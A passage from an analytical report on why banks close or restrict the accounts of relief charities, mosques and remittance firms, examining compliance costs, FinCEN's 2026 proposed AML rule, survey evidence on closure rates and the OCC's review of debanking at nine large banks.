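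FinCEN found that UBS's violations were wilful, so cases like that differ from an honest mistake about one charity. Morrison Foerster, a law firm, describes recent enforcement as concentrating on wilful misconduct and repeat offenders. A 1 in 100,000 chance of a £50 million fine from a single charity is therefore probably far too high an estimate for a careful bank. Takáts's last assumption is a counterargument, because staff decide with little information and an examiner judges them years later, knowing the outcome. Under sanctions law, liability is strict, so a bank can be liable whatever its staff knew.

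The danger of terrorist financing is also real. By the estimate Takáts gives, the hijackers of 11 September 2001 and their backers moved about half a million dollars, roughly eight payments the size of Aldermoor's. The money often comes from lawful sources, so a charity's honest donors and tidy accounts do not rule out terrorist financing. In June FDD (2026), an American national security think tank, told FinCEN that excessive rules drive banks to drop immigrants and small businesses, and also that Russia, Iran, China and the drug cartels study banks' controls for gaps. If banks did not scrutinise relief charities, people who wanted to hide illegal payments would have a good reason to found one.

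No law requires a bank to serve everyone at a loss. Spencer Fane's *The Debanking Minefield* (2026), a law firm's guide, describes the relationship between bank and customer as "primarily one of contract and choice" and finds no right to banking services in the American Constitution or any federal statute. A bank that loses £940 a year on a charity must recover the money from other customers or from its shareholders. If it is the only bank willing to accept such losses, it will attract the customers its rivals have dropped, as Merchants Bank of California did with transfers to Somalia, and both its losses and its risk will grow.

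### A wrong target or a public cost

The proxy explanation is that banks pursue a faulty target and would behave differently with a better one. The banks' reply is, in effect, that the target is tolerable but the work is expensive, and that governments have left private companies to pay for a public service.

The worked account partly separates the two. Its £740 of reviews and due diligence is work that someone has to do and pay for. The £500 of expected fines is what regulators charge for one kind of mistake, and they could change it without anyone doing less work. If regulators never fined a bank that had taken reasonable care, the expected fines might fall to nothing, but the bank would still lose £440. If the government paid for all the checks and left the fines alone, the bank would lose £200, so neither change would make the account profitable without the other.

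Congress has partly accepted the banks' point. The Anti-Money Laundering Act of 2020 requires regulators to take into account that banks spend "private compliance funds for a public and private benefit". The checks help the police and protect the public as well as the bank itself, so there is a fair case for the public to share the cost.

However, the wrong target also makes the checks more expensive. Some of the £500 may go on questions about donors that no rule requires, and some of the £240 on a Ramadan surge like the one a reviewer cleared the year before. Staff do this work because an examiner might criticise a gap in the file but never a needless question. Banks would have more reason to trim such work if closing the account had a downside for them.

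Wholesale closures do little to show whether banks are chasing proxies or counting costs. Spencer Fane cites a 2023 Treasury report that found many de-risking decisions "indiscriminate" and "overly broad". A bank counting its costs would behave the same way, because examining one charity properly may cost more than the charity brings in, and dropping them all without looking is cheapest. A clearer test would be to reduce the risk of fines while leaving the cost of the work roughly unchanged, and see whether banks kept more of these customers. FinCEN's April 2026 proposal comes close to this test.

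### Putting a price on wrongful closure

The US government has begun to discourage some account closures. An executive order of August 2025 called for banking decisions to be based on individual, objective and risk-based analysis. It also told regulators to stop using "reputation risk", the danger that a customer will embarrass the bank, in their supervision. A rule that took effect in June 2026 forbids the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) from criticising a bank on that ground or pressing it to drop customers over their religion, politics or lawful but unpopular business.

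Banks now face some pressure over the customers they restrict or refuse. In December 2025 the OCC reported that all nine of the large banks it examined had restricted customers in sectors such as firearms, tobacco and digital assets, or escalated them for further review. It has said such findings can affect a bank's licences and acquisitions. In June 2026 newspapers reported that the Justice Department had subpoenaed major banks. Florida requires banks to attest every year, under penalty of perjury, that they do not refuse customers over religion, politics or business sector.

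In the worked example, these measures add a cost to closing an account, which used to cost the bank almost nothing. They may do little for the customers this report covers. A relief charity that loses its account because it pays people in Yemen has not obviously been penalized for its religion or politics, and the bank can cite the country, the cash and the unfamiliar partner as documented financial risks. Measures of this kind could even lead banks to make the same decisions and document them more thoroughly.

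### FinCEN's proposed programme rule

On 7 April 2026 FinCEN proposed to rewrite the rule that requires financial institutions to have an AML programme, with written policies and controls, independent testing, a responsible officer and staff training. According to FinCEN (2026), the existing rules contain no standard for judging whether a programme is effective. The new proposal replaces one from July 2024, which banks had criticised as another layer of prescriptive duties.

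The main change is a distinction between establishing a programme and maintaining it. A bank establishes one by designing controls that fit its risks and keeping them up to date, and maintains it by carrying them out "in all material respects". If the design is sound, FinCEN would bring an enforcement action under the programme rule only for a "significant or systemic failure" in carrying out the programme. The federal banking agencies, when acting under authority delegated by FinCEN, would observe the same limit on significant supervisory measures and would have to give FinCEN's director 30 days' notice before taking one, except in urgent cases.

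When deciding whether to act, the director would consider how much "highly useful information" the bank had given law enforcement, and whether it used tools such as artificial intelligence with demonstrable results. FinCEN's *Fact Sheet* (2026) also lists the policy goal of extending financial services to people who lack them as a consideration. In terms of Takáts's model, FinCEN would lower the expected fine for an isolated miss and begin to reward the quality of reports. Both changes should reduce "crying wolf", or excessive reporting.

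FinCEN presents the proposal partly as a remedy for debanking. It expects banks with more discretion to avoid "one-size-fits-all approaches to customer risk" and to face less pressure to close accounts. For charities, though, the details are mixed:

- Banks would have to direct more attention to higher-risk customers and less to lower-risk ones. That helps a cricket club. A relief charity whose bank rates it as high risk because of Yemen could face more questions than before.
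- Examiners should not replace a bank's reasonable judgement with their own. An examiner could not easily push a bank to drop a mosque, but could not easily object to a rating that treats every mosque as risky either.
- FinCEN's example of an unreasonable programme is a bank that learns a type of customer is high risk and keeps treating it as low risk. Charities suffer mostly from the reverse mistake.
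- FinCEN warns banks not to dismiss deposits that look like structuring as being of little value to the police, so Larkfield's Monday deposits would still need an explanation.
- The programme duties would cover remittance businesses, but the higher bar for enforcement would protect only banks. FinCEN has asked the public whether to extend it.

The proposal also doesn't change criminal liability under the Bank Secrecy Act or sanctions law, and a payment to a wrong name in Taiz would do the most damage under sanctions law. If the proposal made a fine a tenth as likely, the account in the worked example would lose £490 a year instead of £940. With perfect software as well, it would lose £250 a year.

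Lawyers disagree about how much of FinCEN's proposed rule is new. Subject to Inquiry's *Old Wine New Bottles* (2026), a law firm blog post, argues that many of the core elements restate long-standing requirements, and notes that FinCEN said as early as 2014 that it acts only on systemic or egregious failures. If so, banks have been closing accounts for years under nearly the same policy, and writing it into a rule may change little. Another reason for caution is that the Charity & Security Network, after hearing from 20 nonprofits and 11 financial institutions, concluded that American rules, which were already supposed to be risk-based, were not risk-based as applied to nonprofits. The argument for expecting more change is that a published rule, with FinCEN able to comment before an agency acts, binds individual examiners more tightly than a statement of policy did.

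CSBS, the national association of state bank regulators, supports judging design and implementation separately but wants consultation with FinCEN to be optional, so that it does not slow examinations.

By early December 2026 FinCEN had not issued a final rule. The comment period closed on 9 June. The OCC, the FDIC and the regulator of credit unions had made matching proposals in April, and the Federal Reserve made its own on 7 July. According to Paul, Weiss' *FinCEN Proposes Program Rule to Fundamentally Reform BSA/AML Compliance* (2026), the changes would take effect twelve months after a final rule, so banks will work under the current rule until at least late 2027.

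On 17 November 2026, FinCEN proposed changes to the due diligence information that banks must collect about the people who own or control a business customer. FDIC (2026) welcomed the proposal because it would give banks more freedom to focus on the greatest threats. WilmerHale's *FinCEN Proposes Revisions to Beneficial Owner Information Collection* (2026) reports that the changes concern how often banks collect the information and the owners' immigration status. Collecting it less often would make an account cheaper to keep. Many remittance businesses would find a question about immigration status harder to answer than most firms would, because their owners are often migrants.

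## How many nonprofits lose accounts or payments

A bank can have a financial reason to drop charities without dropping many of them. It is hard to establish how many charities banks drop, because neither British nor American regulators publish a regular count of nonprofits that lose their accounts. Most of the available figures come from surveys with different questions and respondents, although they are often quoted as if they all measured the same thing.

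### Four harms and who has counted them

A bank can refuse to open an account, delay a payment, freeze an account so that the customer cannot use the money in it, or close the account. Suppose an American correspondent bank holds the charity Aldermoor's $60,000 for five weeks. Aldermoor's own bank then freezes the charity's account while checking the trustees' identities, and closes it two months later. Two other banks turn Aldermoor down before a third accepts it.

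Aldermoor has suffered all four harms, so it would count towards four percentages in a survey, and adding them together would count it four times. The banks' statistics would show two refused applications and one closure. A researcher who asked only whether Aldermoor had a bank account would find no problem.

The most widely quoted British figures come from *The Landscape of Debanking Within Muslim Charities*, published in January 2025 by the Muslim Charities Forum, a network of Muslim-led charities, after working with the University of Aberdeen. The Charity Finance Group (CFG), an association for people who manage charities' money, surveyed a much larger group for its *Charity Banking Challenges 2024* (2024). The Charity Commission asks trustees in England and Wales about banking every year for its *Research with Trustees* (2026). The FCA's *UK Payment Accounts* (2023) uses figures from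 banks and payment firms instead. The main American survey is still the Charity & Security Network's *Financial Access for U.S. Nonprofits* (2017).

| Survey | Who answered | Refused, or had trouble opening an account | Trouble with payments | Frozen or locked out | Closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muslim Charities Forum | 19 Muslim charities | 68% | 42% | – | 42% |
| CFG, 2024 | 1,907 people answering for charities, about the past two years | 22% | 25% of those working internationally | 12% | 7% |
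| Charity Commission, 2026 | 2,947 trustees, about the past year | 13% | – | 4% | – |
| FCA, 2023 | 34 firms, about all business customers over one year | 0.2–11.4% of applications | – | 0.05–1.8% of accounts | 1.0–6.9% of accounts |
| Charity & Security Network, 2017 | 305 American nonprofits working abroad | 10% | 37% | – | 6% |

The closure column runs from 1% to 42%, and much of that spread comes from who answered and what period they had in mind.

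### Nineteen Muslim charities

Buaras, in *UK Muslim charities face discriminatory debanking crisis, report warns of humanitarian fallout*, gives the Forum's sample as 19 charities. The Forum's percentages therefore mean that 13 charities had trouble opening an account, 8 had their banking services withdrawn, and 8 had significant trouble transferring money.

A different 19 charities would have given different figures. In this survey 42% had lost services, and the 95% confidence interval (Wilson method) runs from about 23% to 64%. For trouble opening an account, the interval runs from about 46% to 85%. Middle East Eye's *UK banking services withdrawn from four in 10 Muslim charities* nonetheless presents the 42% as a fact about British Muslim charities in general.

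The interval accounts only for random sampling error, but these charities were not a random sample because they chose to answer. Newsio's *Muslim charities still being debanked despite Farage furore* (2025) reports that the response rate was "low" and that most charities feared damage to their reputation even when promised anonymity. That fear may have kept charities that had lost accounts from answering, which would make 42% too low. But charities with no banking trouble had little reason to respond, which would make the figure too high.

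Suppose the Forum had approached 100 charities and received 19 replies, 8 of them from charities that had lost services. It could have received those replies whether 20 or 60 of the 100 had lost services.

The period covered matters just as much, and press reports of the 42% don't give it. In CFG's 2024 survey, 7% had an account closed over two years. If that rate held steady and each two-year period were independent, about 30% (1 − 0.93⁵) would lose an account within ten years, which is inside the Forum's interval. But if the Forum's charities were all describing the past two years, chance could not explain the gap, because with a true rate of 7%, a random sample of 19 would contain eight or more charities that had lost an account only about once in 50,000 surveys. The Forum's result could therefore reflect a severe problem particular to Muslim charities, or something near the ordinary rate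 recalled over a long period.

It is also unclear how much these charities lost. Devex's *Debanking has spurred armed groups to storm charities, says new report* quotes the study as describing "a complete withdrawal of banking services" that cut charities off from the financial system. A charity that lost every service at one bank and then found another bank, as Aldermoor did, could also give that answer.

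A related Forum survey found that nearly half of Muslim charities working mainly in Britain had significant banking difficulties, according to The Muslim News. If so, payments to dangerous countries cannot fully explain these difficulties. But 36% of trustees in the Charity Commission's 2026 survey also reported some banking problem, most often with changing contact details or signatories. "Significant" difficulties may be worse than "some", but without a shared definition the figures can't show how much worse off Muslim charities are.

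### Large surveys with few aid charities

CFG's surveys are about a hundred times larger, but a larger sample does not help if the wrong organisations answer. In 2024, 919 of the 1,907 respondents came from youth services, and 62% represented organisations with incomes below £10,000 a year. A Brownie leader who cannot remove a former treasurer's name from the account has a real problem, but it is different from Aldermoor's.

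The 2024 summary reports that 12% of charities had accounts frozen or closed. In the detailed findings, banks had closed the accounts of 7%, while 12% had lost access to their money, for example through a frozen account or a cancelled card. Between 12% and 19% therefore had at least one of these problems, depending on how many had both.

Charities working abroad had much more trouble with payments. A quarter of those operating internationally had difficulty sending money overseas, as did 75% of those doing international development work. These groups are probably small, since only 79 respondents gave "overseas" as an area of operation. If the 25% refers to those respondents, it represents about 20 charities, and the 75% comes from a group of no more than 26 or so. The pattern is plausible because each extra bank that handles a payment can stop it, but the 75% is about as uncertain as the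 Forum's figures.

CFG (2026) had 2,416 responses, of which 1,665 came from youth services, mostly Girlguiding groups, and 107 from faith organisations. International aid is not among the 15 most common fields of work it lists, the smallest of which had 13 respondents. The Muslim Charities Forum helped to publicise the survey, but the results provide very little information about aid or Muslim charities.

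CFG's figures are also a poor guide to change over time. According to the 2026 report, the share of charities struggling to change signatories fell from 75% to 53%. In an earlier CFG analysis of charities with incomes under £1 million, the share rose by 36.5 points to 53.6%. Small charities made up the great majority of respondents in both years, so the two results cannot both be right. The number of charities reporting problems with identity checks fell from 254 to 143, or from 13% to 6% of respondents. That is probably a real improvement, though the 2026 report also gives a figure of 35% for charities that had faced inappropriate identity and money-laundering checks in 2024.

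The Charity Commission's survey is the best British guide to charities in general. For the 2026 survey, the Commission emailed 24,000 trustees, chosen to match the spread of charities by income, and added 6,000 Welsh charities. About one in ten replied, and the researchers weighted the answers by income and region. The share of charities that had an account frozen or were blocked from using it was 6% in 2024, 5% in 2025 and 4% in 2026.

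The share of trustees who don't deal with the bank grew from 14% to 19% over those years. Without them, the figures are about 7%, 6% and 5%, which is still a fall. Trouble opening an account also fell, from 18% in 2024 to 13% in both 2025 and 2026. CFG puts the number of registered charities in the UK at 204,000, so if 4% were locked out each year, that would be about 8,000 charities.

Charities are also "blocked out" for many reasons besides suspicion. Charity Times' *Frozen accounts and lost records blighting charities' banking experience, regulator finds* describes a bank that froze an account after asking for scanned identification from more than 60 trustees, many of them elderly and without internet banking. Another charity lost access because a bed-bound trustee with cancer could not sign a document. Neither case was related to where the charity sent its money.

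In the 2026 survey, 60% of trustees who reported a freeze said the bank had resolved it within three months, 20% said it took longer and 7% said it was never resolved. A year earlier, 32% had waited more than three months. Opening an account was harder, and 16% of those who had trouble doing so never resolved the problem.

In the Charity Commission's *Research with Trustees* (2025), 58% of trustees whose charity used Barclays reported some banking problem, compared with 34% of those using CAF Bank, which specialises in charities. By 2026 Barclays was in line with other banks. A bank's own procedures can evidently make a large difference to its charity customers, and can change within a year. The survey had no questions about account closures or delayed payments abroad, and it breaks banking problems down by bank and income but not by faith or country of work.

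### What banks told the regulator

The FCA asked 34 firms how many customers they had refused, suspended or dropped between July 2022 and June 2023. Some firms counted customers and others counted accounts, so the FCA could not calculate an average and instead published the range covering the middle half of firms. Closure rates for business accounts were below 1.0% at a quarter of firms and above 6.9% at another quarter. The FCA did not weight the figures by size, so a small payment firm counts as much as Barclays. It also discarded figures from firms whose data implied rates above 100%.

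Payment firms, which hold and move money but are not banks, closed a far larger share of their business accounts than banks and building societies did. The middle range of closure rates was 5.4–20.5% for payment firms and 0.5–5.3% for banks and building societies. Payment firms are one of the few alternatives for charities that banks have turned away.

CFG's 7% over two years is about 3.5% a year, well within the FCA's range for all business customers. On these figures, British charities in general do not lose accounts unusually often. The comparison is rough because the FCA's figures include dormant accounts, which charities rarely count when they report losing an account.

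Dormancy and financial crime were by far the most common reasons firms gave. The financial crime category included both actual suspicion and customers' failure to supply documents, which the FCA describes as materially different. For business customers, some firms also cited the cost of serving them or of complying with financial crime rules. That seems inconsistent with the reply of UK Finance, the banks' trade association, to the Forum's study. Newsio quotes the association as saying that decisions to restrict or close accounts are "based solely on the need to comply with regulatory obligations".

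Firms reported more refusals, suspensions and closures for nonprofits, digital asset businesses and trustees than for other business customers. This ranking is by number, not rate, so it isn't strong evidence that banks single nonprofits out. For example, a bank that closed the accounts of 300 of its 30,000 nonprofit customers and 30 of its 300 pawnbrokers would have closed more nonprofit accounts, but only 1% of them, compared with 10% of the pawnbrokers' accounts. Many firms also did not record their customers' sectors, which makes the best-recorded groups look the worst affected.

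The FCA's follow-up work showed that such data can mislead. In 2023, the middle range of firms' refusal rates for basic bank accounts, which are simple accounts for individuals, ran from 1.0% to 35.7%. FCA staff then found that much of the difference came from how firms recorded applications. A firm that checked for financial crime before the basic account application began recorded very few refusals, because it had already turned people away.

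The 2024 review also reported a concern from representatives of Muslim communities that banks were more likely to reject applicants with "Muslim-sounding" names. The FCA told firms to monitor automated application systems for worse outcomes among particular groups. It did not publish rejection rates by name or religion, so the concern remains untested.

### American nonprofits and remittance businesses

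The Charity & Security Network's study has a better design than any of the British charity surveys. Its researchers drew a random sample from a list of 8,665 American nonprofits that work abroad, and 305 took part. About two-thirds had some difficulty with banks, and 15% had difficulty constantly or regularly. Slow transfers were the most common problem, followed by higher fees and unusual requests for documents. Payments to places outside war zones were also affected.

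Closures affected 6% of the nonprofits sampled, with a 95% interval of roughly 4% to 9%. That rate would mean about 520 closures among the 8,665 organisations from which the sample was drawn. The Network campaigns on the issue and relied on what nonprofits told it, but a group that wanted to exaggerate would probably not have chosen a random sample. The study's main weaknesses are its age and its lack of a comparison group, which leaves unclear how far the problems are specific to nonprofits, since a small exporter might also wait weeks for a transfer.

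The Institute for Social Policy and Understanding (ISPU), an American research group that studies Muslims, asked members of different faiths whether they had faced difficulties with banks and other financial companies. About 27% of Muslims had, the highest share of any faith group, according to its 2023 report *Banking While Muslim*. The Bridge Initiative's *Report on #BankingWhileMuslim Analyzes Financial Islamophobia* (2023) describes problems with activities ranging from running a charity to buying cinema tickets through a payment app. The survey result supports the claim that Muslims have more trouble with financial companies than others do, but the survey was of individuals, so it does not give a closure rate for mosques or aid charities.

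Canadian Muslim charities have also consistently raised concerns that AML and sanctions rules have a discriminatory effect on their work, according to *Humanitarianism & the Exclusion of Muslim Charities from the Financial Sector*, published in April 2026 by the University of Toronto's Institute of Islamic Studies.

The broadest survey of remittance businesses is the World Bank's, published in 2015 for the G20 group of large economies. Governments, banks and 82 money transfer firms answered. Twenty-eight percent of the firms said they could no longer get banking services, as did 45% of the agents who work for such firms. These rates are much higher than those for charities in general. They may be too low, since firms that closed after losing their accounts could not answer, but firms with a grievance had more reason to take part.

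In 2018, GAO estimated from a survey that 80% of banks near the Mexican border had closed at least some accounts for reasons connected with AML risk. This is the share of banks, not of accounts, so a bank that closed one account counts the same as a bank that closed a thousand. GAO also reported that year on interviews with 12 American money transmitters that served Haiti, Liberia, Nepal and Somalia. Nine of them had turned to channels outside the banking system, such as couriers and armoured trucks, after losing accounts or having them restricted. Treasury officials replied that they saw no evidence that remittances were falling or becoming more expensive to send, which could also be true because money sent by courier still arrives.

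### What late money does to aid

The Forum's study contains the most serious accounts of harm. One charity running a hospital in a conflict zone could not pay its doctors and nurses for two months. Another, which supported Syrian refugee children with cancer in Turkey, waited a year for a payment. A third received an eviction notice for a shelter because the money had not arrived. A charity working in the Middle East said that unpaid local vendors came to its offices "demanding payment at gunpoint".

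The charities told these stories anonymously, so nobody outside the study can check which bank stopped the money, or why. The stories are plausible because an aid charity's local staff and suppliers seldom have enough savings to get through a long delay. They also show that a delayed payment can do more damage than a closed account. A charity that loses its account with 60 days' notice may find another bank in time, whereas the hospital's staff went unpaid even though the money existed.

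Less dramatic effects were more common. In the Forum's survey, 44% of charities said that delays or closures had damaged their relationships with partners. Some charities also described a strain on their staff, according to Civil Society's *Banks told to improve Islamophobia training as Muslim charities report access issues* (2025). The University of Aberdeen's *Dr Samantha May supervises research report on Muslim Charity Funding* lists loss of life among the effects. Late aid could well have led to deaths, but showing this would require evidence about particular patients and what they would have received on time.

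A 2018 GAO review examined 18 humanitarian projects funded by the US government in Syria, Somalia, Haiti and Kenya. The organisations running 7 of them had banking problems such as delayed or refused transfers, but only one said the problems had harmed its project. Large contractors with government money can cover a gap in funds from their reserves, but a small charity relying on Ramadan donations usually cannot.

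Some charities also find risky ways around the banks. Nearly 20% of respondents to CFG's 2024 survey had compromised their financial management to keep going, for example by using personal accounts or keeping cash at home. In the American study, 42% of nonprofits said they carried cash when they could not send money in time. Cash is hard to trace and easier to steal than money in a bank account.

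### What a sound count would need

Banks' own records are a better starting point than surveys because they include charities that have since shut down or were too nervous to answer. To measure closures, each bank would count the charity accounts in active use at the start of a year and how many of those it had closed by the end. To measure refusals, it would count applicants as well as applications, so that a charity that applied three times is not counted as three charities. For delayed payments, it would record the share of payments held, the share of charities that had a payment held, and the number of days each payment was held.

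The register of charities could supply a total to check the banks' figures against. ODI, the British think tank that criticised Barclays over Somalia, has cited 11,659 charities in England and Wales doing overseas aid or famine relief. That figure is old. It also includes charities that send a single cheque abroad each year, so the count would need to record how much each one sends.

A comparison group has to match the charities in everything except the feature being studied. To find out whether banks treat Muslim aid charities worse, a researcher should compare them with other aid charities of similar income that send similar amounts to the same countries. Comparing them with all charities would mostly measure the difference between charities that send money to countries such as Yemen and charities that work locally.

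The groups also have to be large enough. Suppose banks close the accounts of 4% of Muslim aid charities and 2% of other aid charities in a year. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, a researcher would need (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.02 × 0.98 + 0.04 × 0.96) / 0.02², or about 1,140 charities in each group. Few banks have that many Muslim aid charities as customers, so a regulator would have to combine figures from several banks or several years. Delays are easier to study because they are more common. If 10% of one group and 20% of the other had a payment held in a year, about 200 charities in each would be enough.

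Finally, each record needs a reason from a list that all the banks share, with separate entries for suspicion of crime, missing documents, cost and dormancy.

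## How to tell screening from other causes of closure

A shared list of reasons would make banks' figures easier to compare, but a bank can record a true reason that is only part of the cause. Suppose Larkfield's bank closes the mosque's account in September and records "missing documents". The software had flagged the July payment to Port Sudan, an analyst had asked for the clinic's registration, and the treasurer was away and missed the deadline. The account also earned the bank little, so nobody there tried hard to keep it. The mosque might still have its account if the software had not flagged the payment, the treasurer had met the deadline, or the account had earned the bank more.

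A closure can have several causes, and the account would have stayed open if any one of them had been absent. Besides screening errors, the usual explanations are low profit, missing paperwork, policies about reputation, government pressure and real abuse.

### Profit and paperwork

Screening errors may explain some closures. Well over nine in ten monitoring alerts end without a report, and some closures have followed false information, as at Finsbury Park Mosque. But banks don't normally publish how many closures began with a false alert, so it is hard to tell how often false alerts lead to closures.

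In its De-risking Strategy of April 2023, which Congress had required in the Anti-Money Laundering Act of 2020, the US Treasury concluded that profitability was the main factor in banks' decisions to drop customers, ahead of reputation, unclear regulatory expectations and sanctions. Those most often affected were small and medium-sized money service businesses, nonprofits working in high-risk countries, and foreign banks that sent few payments through their American correspondents. Banks have to do a lot of checking on all of these customers for the revenue they bring in.

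Profit and screening partly overlap as explanations, however, because the Treasury counted the cost of AML compliance as one of the things that determine profit. The invented relief charity that earned its bank £300 a year and needed £740 of checks was unprofitable because of the checks. Low profit is the better explanation if the bank also drops customers with similarly small balances and no alerts. If it keeps those customers and drops only the ones its software flags, the alerts played a part, even if the closure paperwork lists only financial reasons.

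Missing paperwork is a common and often innocent cause of closure. Volunteers change, letters go to former treasurers, and the law requires banks to end relationships when they cannot complete their checks. British firms told the Financial Conduct Authority that financial crime was a leading reason for closures, but they included closures for missing documents in that category.

The date of the request helps to separate paperwork from screening. If Larkfield's bank asked for the trustees' identity documents because the three-year review was due, screening had little to do with the closure. If the request went out two days after the July alert, the alert prompted the request and the account was closed when the trustees missed the deadline. A bank could also check how it treats other customers who don't reply. If it sends a cricket club three reminders but closes a mosque's account after one,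 missing paperwork does not fully explain the closure.

### Two religious groups and their banks

In 2022 Chase, the retail arm of JPMorgan Chase, closed the account of the National Committee for Religious Freedom within weeks of opening it. The group's founder, Sam Brownback, is a former Republican senator and US ambassador for religious freedom. He said a Chase employee later offered to reconsider if the group supplied a list of donors, the political candidates it meant to support and its criteria for choosing them. Chase denied that religion played any part and said the group had not supplied information the bank needed.

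Brownback's account could be explained equally well by a bank's dislike of religious conservatives or by overreaching due diligence. The second is possible because relief charities complain of the same questions about donors, which American regulators do not require banks to ask. Chase's explanation is also plausible, since a bank has good reason to ask a new group that backs candidates where its money comes from. To decide between these explanations, it would help to know how long Chase gave the group to answer and whether it asked new secular campaign groups the same questions. The public evidence consists mostly of the two sides' statements.

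A year later Bank of America closed the accounts of Indigenous Advance Ministries, a Christian charity in Tennessee that works in Uganda. The bank wrote that it had chosen not to serve the charity's type of business. Supporters blamed the charity's religion. The bank said that a connected business collected debts, and that its small-business division did not serve debt collectors. If that is right, neither religion nor screening for crime caused the closure, and documents about the charity's work in Uganda would not have prevented it.

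### The Comptroller's review of nine banks

Complaints like these led to the most extensive official search so far for the causes of account closures. On 7 August 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14331, "Guaranteeing Fair Banking for All Americans". It gave regulators until 5 December to identify banks whose policies had encouraged or required unlawful debanking, and to start correcting those policies, according to American Banker's *Gould focuses on OCC role in debanking fracas*. Regulators also had until 3 February 2026 to search their complaint and supervisory data for unlawful debanking on the basis of religion, according to Kilpatrick Townsend's *Avoiding Prohibited “Debanking” Practices* (2025).

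The legal basis for the religious part was the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. That Act covers lending, so it would help a mosque refused a mortgage because of its faith, but it would be much less use to one that lost an ordinary current account.

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) examined the nine largest national banks: JPMorgan Chase, Bank of America, Citibank, Wells Fargo, U.S. Bank, Capital One, PNC, TD and BMO. It collected nearly 100,000 consumer complaints from its own database and other government and third-party sources. The banks also gave it about 50,000 documents, or 420,000 pages, on their policies and decisions about individual customers, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Report Finds All Nine Largest National Banks Had Debanking Policies* (2026).

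In its preliminary findings of December 2025, the OCC (2025) described banks' restrictions on nine sectors between 2020 and 2023: Arctic oil and gas, coal, firearms, private prisons, payday lending and debt collection, tobacco, adult entertainment, political campaigns, and digital assets. The finding on debt collection makes Bank of America's explanation of the Tennessee closure more believable, though the OCC did not name the banks that had this policy. Some restrictions amounted to refusal, while others required a senior employee's approval. Banks often justified the restrictions by citing how serving the sector might look to the public.

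These findings do not include charities, mosques or remittance businesses. The passage closest to their situation is about individual customers. One bank considered that "clients previously or currently subject to negative media and/or controversy" might need a closer review. Banks also search the news for signs of financial crime, so an old press story about a mosque could lead to a review for either reason, and the mosque could not tell which.

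Adam Levitin, a law professor at Georgetown University, called the OCC's preliminary findings a "nothing burger", according to Banking Dive. He argued that the OCC had found closer review of some lines of business but no denial of service, and that the banks had acted legally. In his view, debanking is unlawful only when it is based on a person's race.

The OCC's final report, published on 14 October 2026, partly answers Levitin's point about denials. *Top regulator says big banks rejected customers over politics* (Brown, 2026) describes several denials. PNC refused a media company a line of credit in 2021 after employees objected to its owners' conservative views. Capital One turned away a gun rights group, a public education group whose political arm endorsed Democrats, and organisations supporting abortion rights. *OCC says nine largest US banks engaged in debanking practices* (Mullick,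 2026) reports that a bank-owned payment processor closed the account of a merchant selling Trump merchandise.

Levitin's argument about legality is harder to answer. PNC's refusal was a decision about credit, but the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not protect political opinions. The report did not lead to immediate fines.

The OCC's strongest general finding is that banks "largely lacked clear and measurable standards and objective risk-based criteria" for judging reputation. Without criteria, staff can act on personal dislike or on caution about an unfamiliar mosque. However, the OCC could not work out how common the practice was, and some of its examples do not show that politics caused a refusal. For example, TD Bank worried about the views of an anti-immigration nonprofit that applied for a pandemic relief loan, but the group withdrew because it did not qualify.

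A bank's files may not show why it turned a customer away, because staff may have written the reasons in them after the decision. JPMorgan Chase repeatedly turned down a conservative retailer between 2021 and 2023, and Brown reports that employees later altered internal records to remove references to the retailer's politics.

### What the review could not find

The OCC's method of reading policies and complaints was good at finding policies on reputation, because banks write these down, some banks published theirs, and customers who suspect political bias complain. It would uncover few errors in AML screening, however many there were. Those errors are in a score or a rule setting, the reviewer's reasons are in a case file, and the customer seldom knows that there was an alert.

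The OCC accepted that AML rules can justify refusing a customer, and warned that banks might use compliance as a "pretext" for turning people away for other reasons. That warning concerns bad faith by bank staff, though an analyst who sincerely believes a false alert about the Larkfield mosque does it just as much harm. In its preliminary findings, the OCC noted that banks often cited financial crime as the reason for their restrictions on digital assets, but it did not test whether that reason was sound. The same question would arise if a bank cited financial crime when restricting a relief charity in Yemen.

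The cases in Brown's and Mullick's accounts of the final report involve conservative and liberal causes and particular industries. None involves a mosque, a Muslim charity or a transfer business serving Muslim migrants. The cases therefore provide no direct evidence of whether banks treat Muslim groups fairly.

The banks' main defence is that regulators made them cautious. JPMorgan Chase said its policies forbid political and religious discrimination and that it has improved its practices. It agreed with the administration that years of scrutiny had made the industry too careful. Banks have previously told Reuters that they imposed restrictions because of financial-crime concerns and regulatory pressure, not prejudice. The Bank Policy Institute supports shifting the focus of supervision from reputation towards "material financial risk".

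The Comptroller, Jonathan Gould, had conceded part of this before the preliminary findings came out. In the American Banker interview, he said that AML rules had at times led banks to drop legitimate customers for fear of their examiners or of legal liability, and that his agency would look at its own role. Gould had a motive to say this, because he belongs to an administration that blames its predecessors, but it is still unusual for a supervisor to admit that supervision leads banks to drop honest customers.

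The campaign against reputation risk may also make the causes of closure harder to tell apart. Kilpatrick Townsend reads the executive order as pushing banks to restate vague worries about reputation as risks they can document, such as a specific AML concern. A bank that would have given "reputation" as its reason in 2022 may give "financial crime" for the same customer in 2026. A rise in closures for financial crime after 2025 might then reflect relabelling, and anyone comparing the years would need to check whether closures for reputation fell by a similar amount.

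Some reputational concerns are legitimate. Public Citizen, an American consumer group, points to Credit Suisse, the Swiss bank that failed in 2023 after customers lost faith in it. Poor anti-money-laundering controls had contributed to its scandals. Damage to a bank's reputation from a laundering case can threaten its survival, but that concern justifies closing a particular charity's account only if there is evidence about that charity.

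### Government pressure and designations

Nicholas Anthony of the Cato Institute argued in December 2025 that the government is behind most known cases of debanking. He divides cases into governmental, operational, political and religious. Governmental debanking can be direct, as when the FDIC asked banks to pause their cryptocurrency activities in 2022 and 2023, or indirect, through laws and regulations. Reuters searched thousands of complaints about closed accounts and found only a few dozen that mentioned politics or religion, which is consistent with his argument.

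Documented cases probably overstate the government's share of closures, because officials' letters come out through freedom-of-information requests and lawsuits, while a bank's calculation that a charity loses money stays inside the bank. Customer complaints are also weak evidence of the cause, since few customers who complain know why they lost their accounts. But bank examinations are secret, which hides informal government pressure as well.

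Anthony's categories also can't be used to tell whether a screening error caused a charity's account to be closed. If a closure counts as governmental whenever AML law lies behind it, nearly every closure caused by a screening error counts too, because the law is the reason banks screen. Congress could use that finding, but it wouldn't help Larkfield's trustees work out whether their bank misread a Ramadan surge or would have closed the account anyway.

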